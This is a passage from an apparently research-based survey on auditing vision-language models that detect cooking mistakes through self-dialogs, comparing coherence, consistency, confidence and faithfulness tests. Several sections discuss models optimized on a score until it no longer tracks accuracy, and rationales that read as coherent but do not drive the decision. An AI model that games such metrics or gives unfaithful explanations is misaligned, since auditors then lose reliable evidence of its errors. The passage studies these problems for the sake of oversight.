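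| Untrained, standard ranking | 60.7% | 40.3% | 0.259 | 3.25 |
| Untrained, coherence ranking and examples | 67.8% | 75.5% | 0.464 | 3.46 |
| Trained, standard ranking | 62.2% | 75.7% | 0.318 | 2.33 |
| Trained, coherence ranking and examples | 64.2% | 95.0% | 0.304 | 1.81 |

Training raised relevance as high as 95.0%, but accuracy reached only 64.2%, which is 3.6 points below the untrained model with the same ranking and examples. The two middle rows are stronger evidence of this mismatch because their relevance is nearly identical, yet their accuracy differs by 5.6 points, too much to attribute to chance.

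#### Why accuracy did not follow

Storks and colleagues suspect that highly relevant questions are often too hard to answer. In one example, the instruction was to put soil around a tomato seedling with a trowel, and a generated question was "Is the soil placed around the seedling with the trowel in the person's hand?" The question is highly relevant because either answer would nearly settle whether the instruction was carried out. But to answer it, the model has to find the soil, the seedling, the trowel and the hand, and work out how they relate. If the answer is "No", the auditor can't tell which part was missing.

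This fits the definition of relevance, which rewards questions that nearly restate the task. It also fits the team's plots of individual dialogs, where many had zero informativeness after training because LLaVA had answered "Unsure".

The shorter dialogs may also have contributed. The trained model asks 1.81 questions on average instead of 3.46, so it collects less evidence and has fewer chances to make up for a wrong answer.

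#### The length penalty

To encourage simpler questions, the team tried a length penalty. During beam search, the system scores a question Q as follows, where |Q| is its length in tokens:

Score(Q) = log-probability(Q) / |Q|^l

The length penalty l is normally 1, which makes the score the average log-probability per token. The team set l to −1, which multiplies the log-probability by the length instead. Suppose a 6-token question has a log-probability of −6 and a 12-token question has one of −9. With l = 1, the scores are −1 and −0.75, so the longer question scores higher. With l = −1, they are −36 and −108, so the shorter question scores higher.

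The team applied the penalty both when generating the training data and when testing the new model.

| Ranking of the trained model's questions | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Relevance with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2% | 61.7% | 93.5% |
| Standard, with examples | 63.7% | 67.0% | 56.4% |
| Coherence | 62.3% | 63.1% | 97.5% |
| Coherence, with examples | 64.2% | 62.9% | 97.7% |

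In three of the four versions, accuracy hardly changed and relevance was above 93%. The fourth, which used standard ranking with the example-based candidates, reached 67.0% accuracy, about as high as the best untrained version. It had by far the lowest relevance of the four and asked the most questions, at 4.05 per dialog.

The team takes this as further evidence of a trade-off between relevance and accuracy. It is weaker evidence that difficult questions are the cause, because shorter questions should then have helped more often, unless they were just as hard to answer. "Is the soil in place?" is short but still requires the model to judge most of the task at once. A more direct test would have people count the separate facts each question asks about, and then compare how often LLaVA answers correctly for questions with one, two or three facts.

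### Relevance and accuracy across versions

The team's results cover 18 versions of LLaVA. Six are untrained, and the other twelve come from three training runs, one of which left the example-based candidates out of the training data. Across these versions, relevance ranges from 35% to 98%, but its correlation with accuracy is about −0.2, so it would not help to pick out the more accurate versions.

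Reference-adjusted informativeness tracks accuracy much better, with a correlation of about 0.86. The three versions with an accuracy of 67% or more also have the three highest adjusted scores. However, the adjusted score uses the true label, so part of the correlation comes from its definition. The paper does not report averages for the unadjusted score. These correlations are only descriptive, since the 18 versions share one model and one test set.

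Comparing models does not support using relevance as an audit signal either. Among the four standard versions, GPT-4o had the highest relevance (54.0%) and the lowest decision accuracy (55.4%), while InstructBLIP had the highest accuracy with a relevance of only 17.5%. The comparison is rough because the procedure was changed for GPT-4o, but ranking these models by relevance clearly does not give their order of accuracy.

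Within a single version, more relevant dialogs may still lead to better decisions. An auditor needs to know whether they do when deciding which of a system's verdicts to trust. *Believing without Seeing* tested its own scores this way, by comparing right and wrong answers from the same model. For self-dialogs, an auditor could sort the 2,000 test examples by relevance or plain informativeness and compare the accuracy of the top and bottom quarters. With 500 examples in each, a difference of about 6 points would be large enough to distinguish from chance.

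### Consistent answers to sub-questions

A different approach is to ask the same sub-questions repeatedly and measure how often the answers agree. *TRACE* (Imani, Moon and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions in mathematics and science. A language model first splits each problem into sub-questions and records which ones depend on earlier answers. For a geometry problem, the first sub-questions might be about the coordinates of two points, and the next about the slope of the line between them. The VLM under test works through the sub-questions several times, with some randomness. Each run is called a reasoning path.

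The main measure is path mean consistency. For each sub-question, it finds the share of all paths, including the one being scored, that have the same answer as the scored path. It then averages these shares. For example, if there are ten paths and four sub-questions, and a path's answers match 10, 9, 8 and 3 of the paths, its consistency is (1.0 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3) / 4 = 0.75.

| Model | Benchmark | Consistency when the final answer was right | Consistency when it was wrong |
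|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | TIGER | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | MMMU-Pro | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 | MMMU-Pro | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | MMMU-Pro | 0.85 | 0.77 |

Paths that led to the right answer were more consistent in every case. Difficulty could explain part of this, since easy problems produce both consistent and correct answers. To adjust for it, the team subtracted each problem's average consistency from the score of each of its paths. Correct paths tended to be slightly above their problem's average, while incorrect ones were widely spread and often below it.

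The team then combined the two signals. They call a path "Reliable-Correct" if consistency is high for the problem as a whole and the path is at least as consistent as the average. For GPT-4.1 on MMMU-Pro, about 73.7% of these paths were correct. In the opposite group, where both were low, about 80.5% were wrong. This grouping is useful for deciding what to check first, but the label "reliable" overstates accuracy, since more than one in four paths in that group was wrong.

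These figures may also be better than an auditor could expect in practice, because Imani and colleagues removed sets of sub-questions that performed worse than answering directly. Doing this requires the true answers, which a deployed system would not have. Removing them also makes the paper's reported gains in accuracy less impressive. Before filtering, working through the sub-questions lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on MMMU-Pro from 54.3% to 48.2%, and Llama 4 Maverick's on TIGER from 79.9% to 70.9%.

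In this procedure, the VLM gives its final answer without the image, so anything the sub-questions miss is lost. Storks and colleagues let the model use the image again when it decides. The drop before filtering gives some idea of how much the stricter design can reduce accuracy.

#### When the majority is wrong

The team also uses the repeated answers to locate errors. When a path's final answer is wrong, they call the earliest sub-answer that differs from the majority the "First Failure Step". This could save an auditor a lot of reading, but one of the paper's examples shows that it is risky.

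The problem asks for angle A in a figure with a circle centred at O. The correct answer is 25°, but one path's final answer is 65°. That path gives 130° for angle AOC, while the majority gives 80°, so the paper marks 130° as the first error. The paper explains that angle A is half of angle AOC, but half of 80° is 40°, not the correct 25°.

The 130° is probably correct. In every path in the example, the neighbouring angle COD is 50°, which leaves 130° for angle AOC if A, O and D lie on a straight line. Two sides of triangle AOC are radii of the circle and therefore equal, so each of its other angles is (180° − 130°) / 2 = 25°. On this reading, the majority was wrong about the sub-question, the method flagged a correct answer to it, and the path's only error was halving 130° in the last step.

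A consistency check misses mistakes that the model makes every time, much as a verifier misses errors that it shares with the model. Still, the check does not depend on an entailment model, and an auditor could add it to a self-dialog by asking each question several times with some randomness in how the model samples its answers.

This work also used a language model to remove sub-questions that essentially repeated the main question. The same filter would suit self-dialogs, where it would catch many of the compound questions that LLaVA learned to ask.

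### Whether the rationale is enough to answer the question

Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis (2026), in *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models*, tested more directly whether a reader could reach the model's answer from its text alone. They prompted VLMs to think step by step, then had a separate language model answer the question using the rationale but not the image. They call the result rationale sufficiency. An entailment model does a similar job for self-dialogs, but it returns a probability instead of an answer.

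On most of the benchmarks, the judge was about as accurate as the VLM that wrote the rationale. To check the judge, five people each answered 50 questions from the rationale alone, as the judge had.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Judge and VLM | 94.3% |
| People and VLM | 86.2% |
| People and judge | 83.3% |
| Judge and true answer | 76.4% |
| VLM and true answer | 75.9% |
| People and true answer | 69.5% |

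The rationales nearly always supported the VLM's answer, but the answer was wrong about 24% of the time. The judge and the VLM disagreed in only 5.7% of cases. Even if every disagreement had involved a wrong answer, the judge would still have agreed with at least three quarters of the VLM's wrong answers (18.4 of 24.1 percentage points). An auditor who accepted every decision that its text supported would therefore accept most of the mistakes.

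The 94.3% may also overstate how complete the rationales are. The judge is not told to ignore a conclusion stated in the text, so it may sometimes have copied the answer instead of working it out from the evidence. Self-dialogs are a harder test in this respect because they never state the verdict.

The clearest gaps between judge and VLM appeared on WeMath, a set of mathematics problems, where the judge did worse than two of the VLMs whose rationales it read. Sammani and colleagues conclude that these models did not write down all of their intermediate steps. Another possible reason is that the team's 300-token limit cut off some rationales before the calculation was finished. In a separate experiment, cutting off the reasoning at that length lowered most models' accuracy on WeMath.

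### When developers train on the score

Suppose a company shows an auditor dialogs with an average relevance of 95%. If nobody had optimized for relevance, the score might be a sign that the model knows what to check. But if the company had trained the model on relevance, or used it to choose the questions, the score would mostly show that the optimization had worked. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people use it as a target.

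In the LLaVA experiments, training and selection pushed relevance close to its maximum in several versions, while accuracy stayed between 61% and 64%. A score near its maximum has little room to vary, so it does little to distinguish good dialogs from bad ones.

Some of the increase may be specific to the entailment model used for scoring. The question about the seedling, for example, could have scored higher simply because it repeats most of the important words in its instruction. The 95% is hard to interpret until someone rescores the trained model's questions with a different entailment model to see how much of the improvement remains.

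Developers may still have good reason to train on coherence. With standard ranking, the trained LLaVA asked roughly one fewer question than the untrained version and was at least as accurate, within the margin of error, which could be useful in a kitchen assistant. But if a developer trains on coherence, the auditor needs other evidence, preferably human ratings, and should ask which scores the developer used for training, choosing questions and tuning.

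#### Models that train on their own questions

The same concern applies to methods that use a model's own questions and answers as training data. *VisPlay* (He, Huang and colleagues) starts with two copies of a VLM. One writes questions about unlabelled images, and the other answers each question several times. The most common answer is treated as correct.

The questioner earns the highest reward when half of the answers match the most common one. If c is the share that match, the reward is 1 − |2c − 1|, before a deduction for repetitive questions. With ten answers, a 5–5 split earns 1, while a 9–1 split earns 0.2. The answering model then trains on questions with c between 0.25 and 0.75, and earns a reward whenever it gives the most common answer.

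This improved results on standard benchmarks. After three rounds, the average score of Qwen2.5-VL-3B rose from 30.61 to 47.27. Much of the gain seems to come from one test of visual hallucination, on which its score rose from 32.81 to 94.95 by the second round. If the average weights seven benchmarks equally, that test accounts for about 9 points of the gain. The larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 40.41 to 48.61.

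The estimated accuracy of the answers used for training fell from 72% to 61% as the questions became harder. He and colleagues found that the model still improved, from 44.0% to 49.0% on the first round's questions, even though it earned rewards for repeating the wrong answers.

Rewarding a model during training for agreeing with its own most common answer would probably make its answers more consistent even where they are wrong, so an auditor should be careful about using consistency to assess a model trained this way. Imani and colleagues suggest using their consistency measures as rewards in future training, which would make the measures less useful for auditing the resulting models.

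*Self-Evolving Visual Questioner* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues) trains a VLM to ask better questions without human labels. The current model proposes questions about an image. The original model rewrites them to be harder and discards any that are unanswerable or no harder than before. The VLM trains on the remaining questions, learning both to ask and to answer them, and the cycle repeats.

After two rounds, the average score for question quality had risen by about 82%. As with relevance, accuracy did not rise to match. Accuracy at answering questions stayed roughly stable and improved on several benchmarks. The comparison is loose because the models did not use these questions to make decisions.

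As a useful precaution, the team had GPT-5.4, which played no part in the training, score most aspects of the questions without being told which model had written them. But GPT-5.4 still gave higher scores for some of the qualities the filter had selected for, such as requiring a careful search of the image. The questions that Liang, Zhou and colleagues count as good are also very different from those a self-dialog needs. A hard question may be good training material, but in a self-dialog it is more likely to produce a wrong answer or an "Unsure".

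### Newer models and mistake detection today

Storks and colleagues used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o as their reference model, so its large loss of accuracy with a self-dialog may not carry over to newer models. Sammani and colleagues ran a related test on GPT-5.2 using RealWorldQA, a benchmark of questions about everyday photographs. GPT-5.2 scored 73.59% both when it answered directly and when it first thought step by step, and 77.78% when prompted to break the question into parts.

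Small models can still do much worse with the same prompt. Qwen3-VL-2B fell from 65.10% to 52.94%. None of these prompts produced a self-dialog, but the results suggest that a stronger model may avoid the loss Storks and colleagues found with GPT-4o.

Storks and colleagues wrote that, without training for the task, existing mistake detection methods did no better than chance on realistic examples. Ozsoy, Doorenbos and colleagues (2026) have since matched or beaten specially trained systems on several measures with ZeProM, described in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of VLMs for Zero-shot Procedural Mistake Detection*. ZeProM gives a VLM a video of the whole procedure and a numbered list of steps. In a single response, the VLM divides the video into actions, matches each one to a step, and reports and explains any mistakes.

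On EgoPER, which contains cooking videos of five recipes, ZeProM detected errors with an accuracy of 84.1, compared with 79.7 for the best supervised system. On the more varied CaptainCook4D videos, it was slightly behind, at 69.6 against 72.3. These figures are not comparable with LLaVA's 67.8%, because LLaVA had to judge single frames.

ZeProM did less well on area under the curve (AUC), scoring only 60.8 on EgoPER, where guessing would score 50. For a single run with yes-or-no labels, the AUC is the average of the accuracy on mistakes and the accuracy on correct actions. The high error detection accuracy therefore overstates how well one run distinguishes mistakes from correct actions. Averaging in ten more runs raised the AUC to 66.9.

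ZeProM's error detection accuracy fell from 84.1 to 79.2 when Ozsoy and colleagues asked only for the mistakes, without a full breakdown of the video. This is some evidence that writing out intermediate steps as structured text can improve decisions about procedures, though it does not show that the explanations are sound.

The team presents those explanations as examples and does not score them. In one, the model correctly reports that coffee beans had spilled on the table. Elsewhere, it mistook raisins for coffee and a knife for a spoon. An auditor could check the descriptions against the video and use an entailment model to test whether they support the verdicts. But ZeProM is supposed to write an explanation only when it reports a mistake, so if it wrongly accepts a step, the auditor would have only a short description of the action.

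## Comparing coherence scores with the model's confidence

When a VLM decides that the cook has added the tomatoes, it also assigns that decision a probability, which an auditor can easily record. A dialog can score high on coherence and make the VLM more confident without making the decision any more likely to be right, so the decision may be wrong even when the text supports it and the VLM is confident in it.

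### Three quantities that can come apart

The VLM's confidence is the probability it assigns to its decision after receiving the photograph and the dialog. The entailment model's certainty is based on the dialog alone. To estimate the chance that a decision is right, an auditor needs labelled examples to calculate how often similar decisions were right.

In these invented cases, the VLM always decides that the cook has added the tomatoes.

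| Case | VLM's success likelihood | Entailment model's success probability | Share of such decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph, good questions, true answers | 0.95 | 0.95 | 95% |
| Clear photograph, but the VLM asks only whether the bowl is blue | 0.95 | 0.52 | 90% |
| Blurry photograph, good questions, true answers | 0.60 | 0.95 | 85% |
| The VLM mistakes chopped red pepper for tomatoes | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5% |

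In the red pepper example, the two models agree but are both wrong, because the entailment model bases its judgment only on the VLM's false answer.

The decision threshold can also make the system report the verdict to which the VLM assigns the lower probability. For GPT-4o's direct decisions, Storks and colleagues set the threshold at 0.98, so a mistake likelihood of 0.95 would still count as "success". An auditor should therefore record the probability of the reported verdict, not just how far that probability is from 0.5.

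### Information gain in self-dialogs

Storks and colleagues measure the VLM's confidence as information gain, which is one minus the binary entropy of the success likelihood, averaged over the examples. The formula is the same as for informativeness but uses the VLM's probability instead of the entailment model's. Despite its name, information gain does not subtract the VLM's certainty before the dialog, so even a model that asks no questions has an information gain.

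| Model and version | Information gain (bits) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, standard | 0.435 | 60.7% |
| LLaVA, diversity ranking and examples | 0.513 | 67.1% |
| LLaVA, coherence ranking and examples | 0.663 | 67.8% |
| LLaVA trained on coherence, same ranking and examples | 0.742 | 64.2% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 0.793 | 55.4% |
| GPT-4o, deciding directly | 0.736 | 69.2% |

Choosing coherent questions raised both LLaVA's confidence and its accuracy. Preference training then raised its confidence further, while accuracy fell by 3.6 points. The version that chose diverse questions was almost as accurate as the one that chose coherent questions, but much less confident.

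GPT-4o had the highest information gain, at 0.793 bits, and the lowest accuracy, at 55.4%. A model would have about the same information gain if it gave one of the two verdicts a probability of 97% every time. Most of GPT-4o's certainty did not come from the dialog, since it already had 0.736 bits when it decided directly. Storks and colleagues write that its higher confidence is "not necessarily an advantage".

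Across the 18 versions of LLaVA, information gain has a correlation of about 0.96 with relevance and about −0.07 with accuracy. LLaVA became more certain when its questions were more relevant, whether or not its decisions improved. An auditor who checked its average relevance against its average confidence would therefore have found near-perfect agreement but learned almost nothing about accuracy.

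The stopping rule may explain part of this pattern, because it can end a dialog once the success likelihood is close to 0 or 1. The figures are also averages over whole versions, so the more confident decisions within one version may still be right more often. An auditor would have to test this case by case.

### How reasoning inflates confidence

In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) propose a reason why a model's confidence can rise when its accuracy doesn't. As the model reasons, its text converges on an answer, which makes that answer easy to predict by the time the model gives it. The answer's probability then mostly measures how well it fits the reasoning, and is less informative about whether it is correct. They call this implicit answer conditioning. In one of their examples, the correct answer is 2 inches, but the model answers 3 inches with or without reasoning.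 With reasoning, its confidence in the wrong answer rises as the text converges on it.

The team tested four models with and without a prompt to reason first: Gemma3-4B, InternVL3-9B and two sizes of Qwen3-VL. They used four datasets:

- Oxford-IIIT Pet asks for the breed of a cat or dog.
- OK-VQA needs general knowledge as well as the image.
- MMMU-Pro has university-level questions, here presented entirely as images.
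- MathVista has mathematical questions about figures and photographs.

Their main measure is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). Suppose an auditor rejects a model's least confident answers first and tracks the error rate. PRR divides the improvement over random rejection by the improvement that a perfect ranking would achieve. A PRR of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than random rejection, and a negative value is worse. Unlike calibration, PRR depends only on the order of the confidence scores, which is what an auditor needs to choose which decisions to check.

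The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B. Answer probability is the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer. Agreement is the share of ten sampled answers that match the most common one. Each cell shows the result without reasoning, then the result with it.

| Dataset | Accuracy | PRR of answer probability | PRR of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 79.3% → 76.2% | 0.710 → 0.231 | 0.525 → 0.264 |
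| OK-VQA | 55.9% → 52.1% | 0.525 → 0.241 | 0.436 → 0.478 |
| MMMU-Pro | 38.1% → 46.0% | 0.450 → 0.123 | 0.107 → 0.434 |
| MathVista | 63.6% → 70.4% | 0.432 → 0.219 | 0.345 → 0.684 |

Reasoning made answer probability less useful for finding errors in all 16 combinations of model and dataset, including those where reasoning improved accuracy. A version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to reason without being prompted to had the same problem. It reached 80.3% accuracy on MathVista, but the PRR of its answer probability was 0.011, so its confidence was almost useless for finding errors.

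#### Evidence for the mechanism

On MathVista, the model's confidence in its eventual answer rose at nearly the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong. Confidence was also higher when the reasoning mentioned the answer more often, even among wrong answers. Longer reasoning does not seem to explain this, because confidence was lower when the reasoning was longer.

To test this directly, Welch and colleagues masked every mention of the model's answer in its reasoning, then recalculated the probability of the same answer. As a control, they masked an equal number of random tokens. The next table gives the PRR of Qwen3-VL-8B's answer probability on questions where the reasoning had mentioned the answer.

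| Text before the answer | OK-VQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Full reasoning | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Reasoning with the answer masked | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Reasoning with random tokens masked | 0.210 | −0.032 |

On OK-VQA, masking the answer recovered about 94% of the lost ranking quality, which is strong evidence that mentions of the answer inflate confidence. On MathVista, it recovered only about 21%. The rest of a calculation can reveal a masked result, and masking numbers may also damage the calculation. The random masks did far more harm on MathVista than on OK-VQA, which fits the second explanation, but most of the loss on MathVista remains unexplained.

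#### Whether this applies to self-dialogs

A self-dialog never states the verdict, so there is no answer to mask. But Welch and colleagues argue that a text can have the same effect as a stated answer if its meaning points to the conclusion. "The tomatoes are in the bowl" and "There are no tomatoes outside of the bowl" make "Yes" easy to predict when the next question is whether the cook has finished. The close link between relevance and information gain fits this account, though they did not test self-dialogs. An auditor could test this by calculating PRR for the same model's success likelihood with and without the dialog.

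In one experiment, Welch and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B reason and answer repeatedly about each of 200 MathVista questions, using one conversation per question. After the first answer, the model's confidence rose to near certainty because it was mostly repeating itself. This result supports Storks and colleagues' choice to remove each verdict from the dialog before the next question.

### Why agreement holds up better

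Answer probability comes from a single line of reasoning, after the model has reached a conclusion, whereas agreement compares several lines that each start from the image. If the image is ambiguous, those lines may lead to different answers, even if the model is confident in each one.

Suppose five of ten responses answer "2" and five answer "3", each with a probability of 99%. The average answer probability is 99%, but agreement is only 50%. Sampling alone therefore does not solve the problem. When Welch and colleagues averaged answer probabilities over ten samples, reasoning usually made those averages a worse guide too.

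The PRR of agreement rose with reasoning in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. All four exceptions were on Oxford-IIIT Pet, the dataset that requires the least reasoning. Mistake detection often depends on recognising an object or its state, so the gains on mathematics may not carry over to tasks such as deciding whether someone has folded a cloth.

Agreement is also a poor replacement for answer probability when a model answers directly. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered without reasoning, agreement had a lower PRR than answer probability on all four datasets. An auditor comparing a system that answers directly with one that uses self-dialog may therefore need a different confidence measure for each.

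### Asking the model how sure it is

Another option is to ask the model whether its answer is correct and record the probability of "yes". Welch and colleagues found that this probability was less reliable overall than agreement, but was not systematically inflated in the same way. On Oxford-IIIT Pet, it had a higher PRR than agreement for four of the five reasoning models, counting the one trained to reason. It needs only one extra query, so it is worth testing for mistake detection.

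The experiments in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* suggest that confidence scores the model writes out as numbers depend too little on the reasoning, whereas answer probability depends on it too much. The researchers replaced parts of Qwen3-VL-4B's responses with alternatives and measured how the probabilities it assigned to scores from 0 to 10 changed. When they replaced the description of the image, these probabilities barely changed in about 40% of comparisons. After training to improve the model's calibration, that share rose to between 82% and 90%.

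They also compared the model's confidence just before and just after it expressed doubt with phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck". In 78.5% of cases, the difference was at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and confidence did not tend to fall overall.

The calibration training made the confidence scores better at predicting errors. Averaged over ten benchmarks, calibration error fell from 0.432 to 0.116, and the chance that a right answer scored higher than a wrong one rose from about 54% to 76%. A model could achieve this by learning which kinds of question it usually gets right, without checking the rationale for each answer. Its confidence would then help an auditor find wrong answers, but a high score would not show that the rationale was sound.

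### Combining confidence with attention to the image

Usman, Ayub and colleagues (2026), in *VisConf*, combined confidence with a measure of how much a VLM uses the image. They sampled 32 step-by-step responses to each question and gave each response two scores:

- Confidence is high when the model's probabilities for the next token are concentrated on a few options, averaged over the response.
- Visual engagement is the share of the model's attention that goes to the image instead of the text. Attention here means the internal weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next token.

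For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the quarter of responses with the highest confidence was 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the quarter with the lowest. Ranking responses by visual engagement instead gave a gap of 4.8 points, and ranking them by the product of their average confidence and average visual engagement gave a gap of 6.0 points.

These gaps are small. The final VisConf score also rescales confidence relative to the other responses to the same question. Given one right and one wrong response to a question, it ranks the right one higher only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

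The score was more useful for weighting votes. If a response ranks r-th among N, its vote has this weight:

w = (N − r) / (N − 1)

The best response therefore has a voting weight of one and the worst has a weight of zero. The accuracies below are averages over three models, three benchmarks and three sample sizes.

| Way of choosing the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One random response | 50.80% |
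| Response with the highest VisConf score | 53.78% |
| Majority vote | 55.38% |
| Vote weighted by VisConf | 56.36% |

Plain majority voting accounts for most of the improvement, and the weighting adds about one point. This fits Welch and colleagues' finding that agreement carries information that a model's confidence in a single response lacks.

Weighting helps most when a sizeable minority of responses are right. In one example, two people on a bench filled less than 30% of a picture. Only 15 responses gave that answer, while 16 gave "more than half", but the weighted vote was correct. Weighting can also overturn a correct majority. When asked whether there were fewer grey cars than small metallic minivans, InternVL3-8B answered correctly in 17 of 32 responses, but the weighted vote was wrong. Over all the questions, weighting corrected 110 of InternVL3-8B's majority votes and made 53 correct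 ones wrong.

Usman and colleagues acknowledge that attention does not prove that a model has understood an image correctly. A model can attend to the minivans and still miscount them. The rescaling also makes VisConf scores for different questions hard to compare, so an auditor can't use them as they stand to decide which photographs to check first.

### Accepting some decisions and checking the rest

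A kitchen assistant does not have to act on every verdict. In selective answering, the system accepts decisions that score above a threshold and abstains on the others, or passes them to a person. Two quantities describe the result:

Coverage = decisions accepted / all decisions

Risk = wrong decisions accepted / decisions accepted

Srinivasan and colleagues found that a system relying only on the confidence of the VLM BLIP2 could answer fewer than 4% of A-OKVQA questions while keeping its error rate below 10%. With a limit of 20% and confidence scores adjusted on labelled examples, it answered 21.9%. Adding their follow-up questions and entailment check raised this to 36.7%, with an actual error rate of 16.1%.

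The same system sometimes exceeded its error limit. With a 10% limit, its error rate was 14.0%. When the team applied it to OK-VQA without retuning and set a 20% limit, the error rate was 25.7%, so a threshold needs a new test whenever the task changes.

#### What to record

For each case, an auditor should record these alongside the coherence scores:

1. The VLM's probability for the recorded verdict, both with the dialog and when deciding directly. The direct probability needs only one more query, and it may be the better guide if the dialog inflates confidence.
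2. The share of repeated dialogs that reach the same verdict. Because the standard self-dialog involves no randomness, the auditor has to introduce some, by picking randomly among the candidate questions and drawing each "Yes" or "No" according to its probability.
3. The entailment model's probability for the recorded verdict, as a test of answer–rationale agreement.

Ten dialogs for each of 2,000 examples would take LLaVA about 62 hours at its standard speed. The auditor could save time by repeating only the dialogs that would otherwise pass. Ten runs give a rough estimate of the rate of agreement, with a standard error of about 14 percentage points when the true rate is 70%.

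#### Plotting error against coverage

To compare the measures, the auditor sorts labelled cases by one score, from highest to lowest. The auditor then accepts cases in that order and plots the error rate among the accepted cases against the share accepted. The auditor repeats this for each score and draws the curves on the same graph.

For the best version of LLaVA, which was right 67.8% of the time, a useless score would give a roughly flat line at an error rate of 32.2%. With a perfect score, the error rate would stay at zero until coverage reached 67.8%, then rise to 32.2% at full coverage as the wrong decisions were included. A useful score gives a curve between these two. The left end of the curve is unreliable because 5% coverage of 2,000 examples is only 100 decisions, so an error rate of 20% has a standard error of 4 points.

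The auditor should then check whether coherence adds anything to confidence. One way is to group cases with similar confidence and agreement, then compare error rates for high and low coherence within each group. If the rates are about the same, coherence may still help explain a decision, but it doesn't help choose which decisions to accept. Any threshold or combination of scores needs a final test on labelled cases that weren't used to choose it.

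#### High coherence with unstable answers

Suppose the auditor repeats the tomato dialog ten times. In six runs, the VLM answers that the tomatoes are in the bowl and decides "success". In the other four, it answers that they are not and decides "mistake". All ten dialogs could score high on coherence because each answer supports the verdict that follows it. The high scores would then show only that the VLM can justify whichever verdict it reaches.

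The auditor should check where the runs differ. If the same question gets different answers, the uncertainty is about something visible, and a person can check that detail in the photograph. If each question gets a consistent answer but the questions vary between runs, the verdict may depend on which facts the VLM asks about. If the questions and answers are nearly the same and the verdict still changes, the success likelihood is probably close to the decision threshold.

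Until someone has resolved the disagreement, the system should not accept the verdict on the strength of its coherence score.

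## Testing whether the rationale drove the decision

Two VLMs could write the same dialog about the same photograph and both decide that the cook has added the tomatoes, even though only one of them relied on the dialog. The other decided from the photograph and would have given the same verdict whatever the dialog contained. Their coherence scores would be identical because the entailment model receives the same text from both. Adding the photograph or the true label to the calculation wouldn't help, since those are the same too. To tell the two VLMs apart, an auditor has to change something and ask for the decision again.

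A text score could still be indirect evidence of faithfulness if such tests had already shown, for the same model and task, that decisions depend more on high-scoring dialogs than on low-scoring ones. Storks and colleagues did not look for this link. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that written reasoning is not enough for trustworthy interpretability without further verification, and ask researchers to report faithfulness tests next to any claim that relies on such reasoning. Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) criticize evaluations in *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations* for rarely detecting plausible but unfaithful explanations, because they mostly measure accuracy and format.

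An auditor can start with the dialog, which is cheap to change, and then move on to the photograph.

### Changing the answers in the dialog

The auditor takes a finished dialog, flips one answer, and asks the model to decide again, keeping the photograph, instruction and other answers the same. The dialog should not continue after the flip, since new questions could undo its effect. A sensible answer to flip is the one that changes the entailment model's success probability the most.

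Suppose the auditor flips the key answer in 100 dialogs and 30 decisions change. If the decision step involves no randomness, the flip caused the change in those 30 cases. The 95% confidence interval for the rate at which flips change decisions is about 22% to 40%.

A changed decision doesn't show that the VLM used the answer as a reader would. A VLM that associates "No" with failure might change its decision to "mistake" after "No, there are no cherry tomatoes outside of the bowl", even though that answer is evidence of success, so the auditor should check the direction of each change. The auditor can also flip the answer to an irrelevant question, such as whether the bowl is blue. If that changes 25 decisions out of 100, the VLM is mostly reacting to any change in its input. If it changes only two, the content of the key answer probably matters.

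The 70 unchanged decisions are harder to interpret. Several things could explain them:

- The photograph settles the case, and the VLM rightly rejects the false answer.
- Other answers in the dialog support the same verdict.
- The success likelihood moved but did not cross the threshold. The most accurate version of LLaVA reported a mistake only above a mistake likelihood of 0.74, so its success likelihood could fall from 0.95 to 0.30 without changing the verdict.
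- The VLM ignores the dialog.

Recording the success likelihood before and after the flip shows whether the flip changed it by too little to cross the threshold. Flipping every answer that supports the verdict shows whether the other answers kept the verdict the same when only one was flipped.

To find out whether the photograph explains the unchanged decisions, the auditor can have people check the original key answers against it. Suppose that 80 were true and 20 were false. Flipping a true answer puts an error into the dialog, while flipping a false one removes an error. The table gives two invented results, each with a total of 30 changed decisions.

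| Original key answer | Dialogs | Decisions changed by VLM A | Decisions changed by VLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 80 | 14 | 24 |
| False | 20 | 16 | 6 |

VLM A changes its decision in 80% of cases where the flip corrects the dialog, but in only about 18% where the flip introduces an error. It seems to compare the dialog with the photograph, as a user would want. VLM B changes 30% of its decisions in both groups, so there is no sign that it checks the text. This difference would not show in the overall rate of 30%.

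#### Deleting answers

The auditor can replace an answer with "Unsure", which the system already uses, instead of flipping it. This removes evidence without adding a falsehood. If the VLM's decision changes, the answer was necessary for the original decision. If the decision stays the same, the answer was unnecessary, though it may still have contributed.

If the whole dialog is deleted, the model makes its decision directly. Storks and colleagues tested models with and without the dialog, but used a different mistake threshold for each version, so some of GPT-4o's verdicts could differ even where its probabilities were the same. A test of the dialog's influence should compare the probabilities or use one threshold for both versions.

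#### When text matters for the wrong reason

A large effect from changing the text does not prove that the reasoning in it matters. Rahimiakbar and colleagues showed this with 50 photographs in which they recoloured an object. They added misleading hints about the colour to both the image and the question, supplied the start of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's response, and scored its choice among the possible answers.

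| Text supplied before the answer | Correct answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| The model's rationale from a run with the hints | 3 |
| Its rationale from a run without the hints | 30 |
| Only its answer from the run without the hints | 38 |
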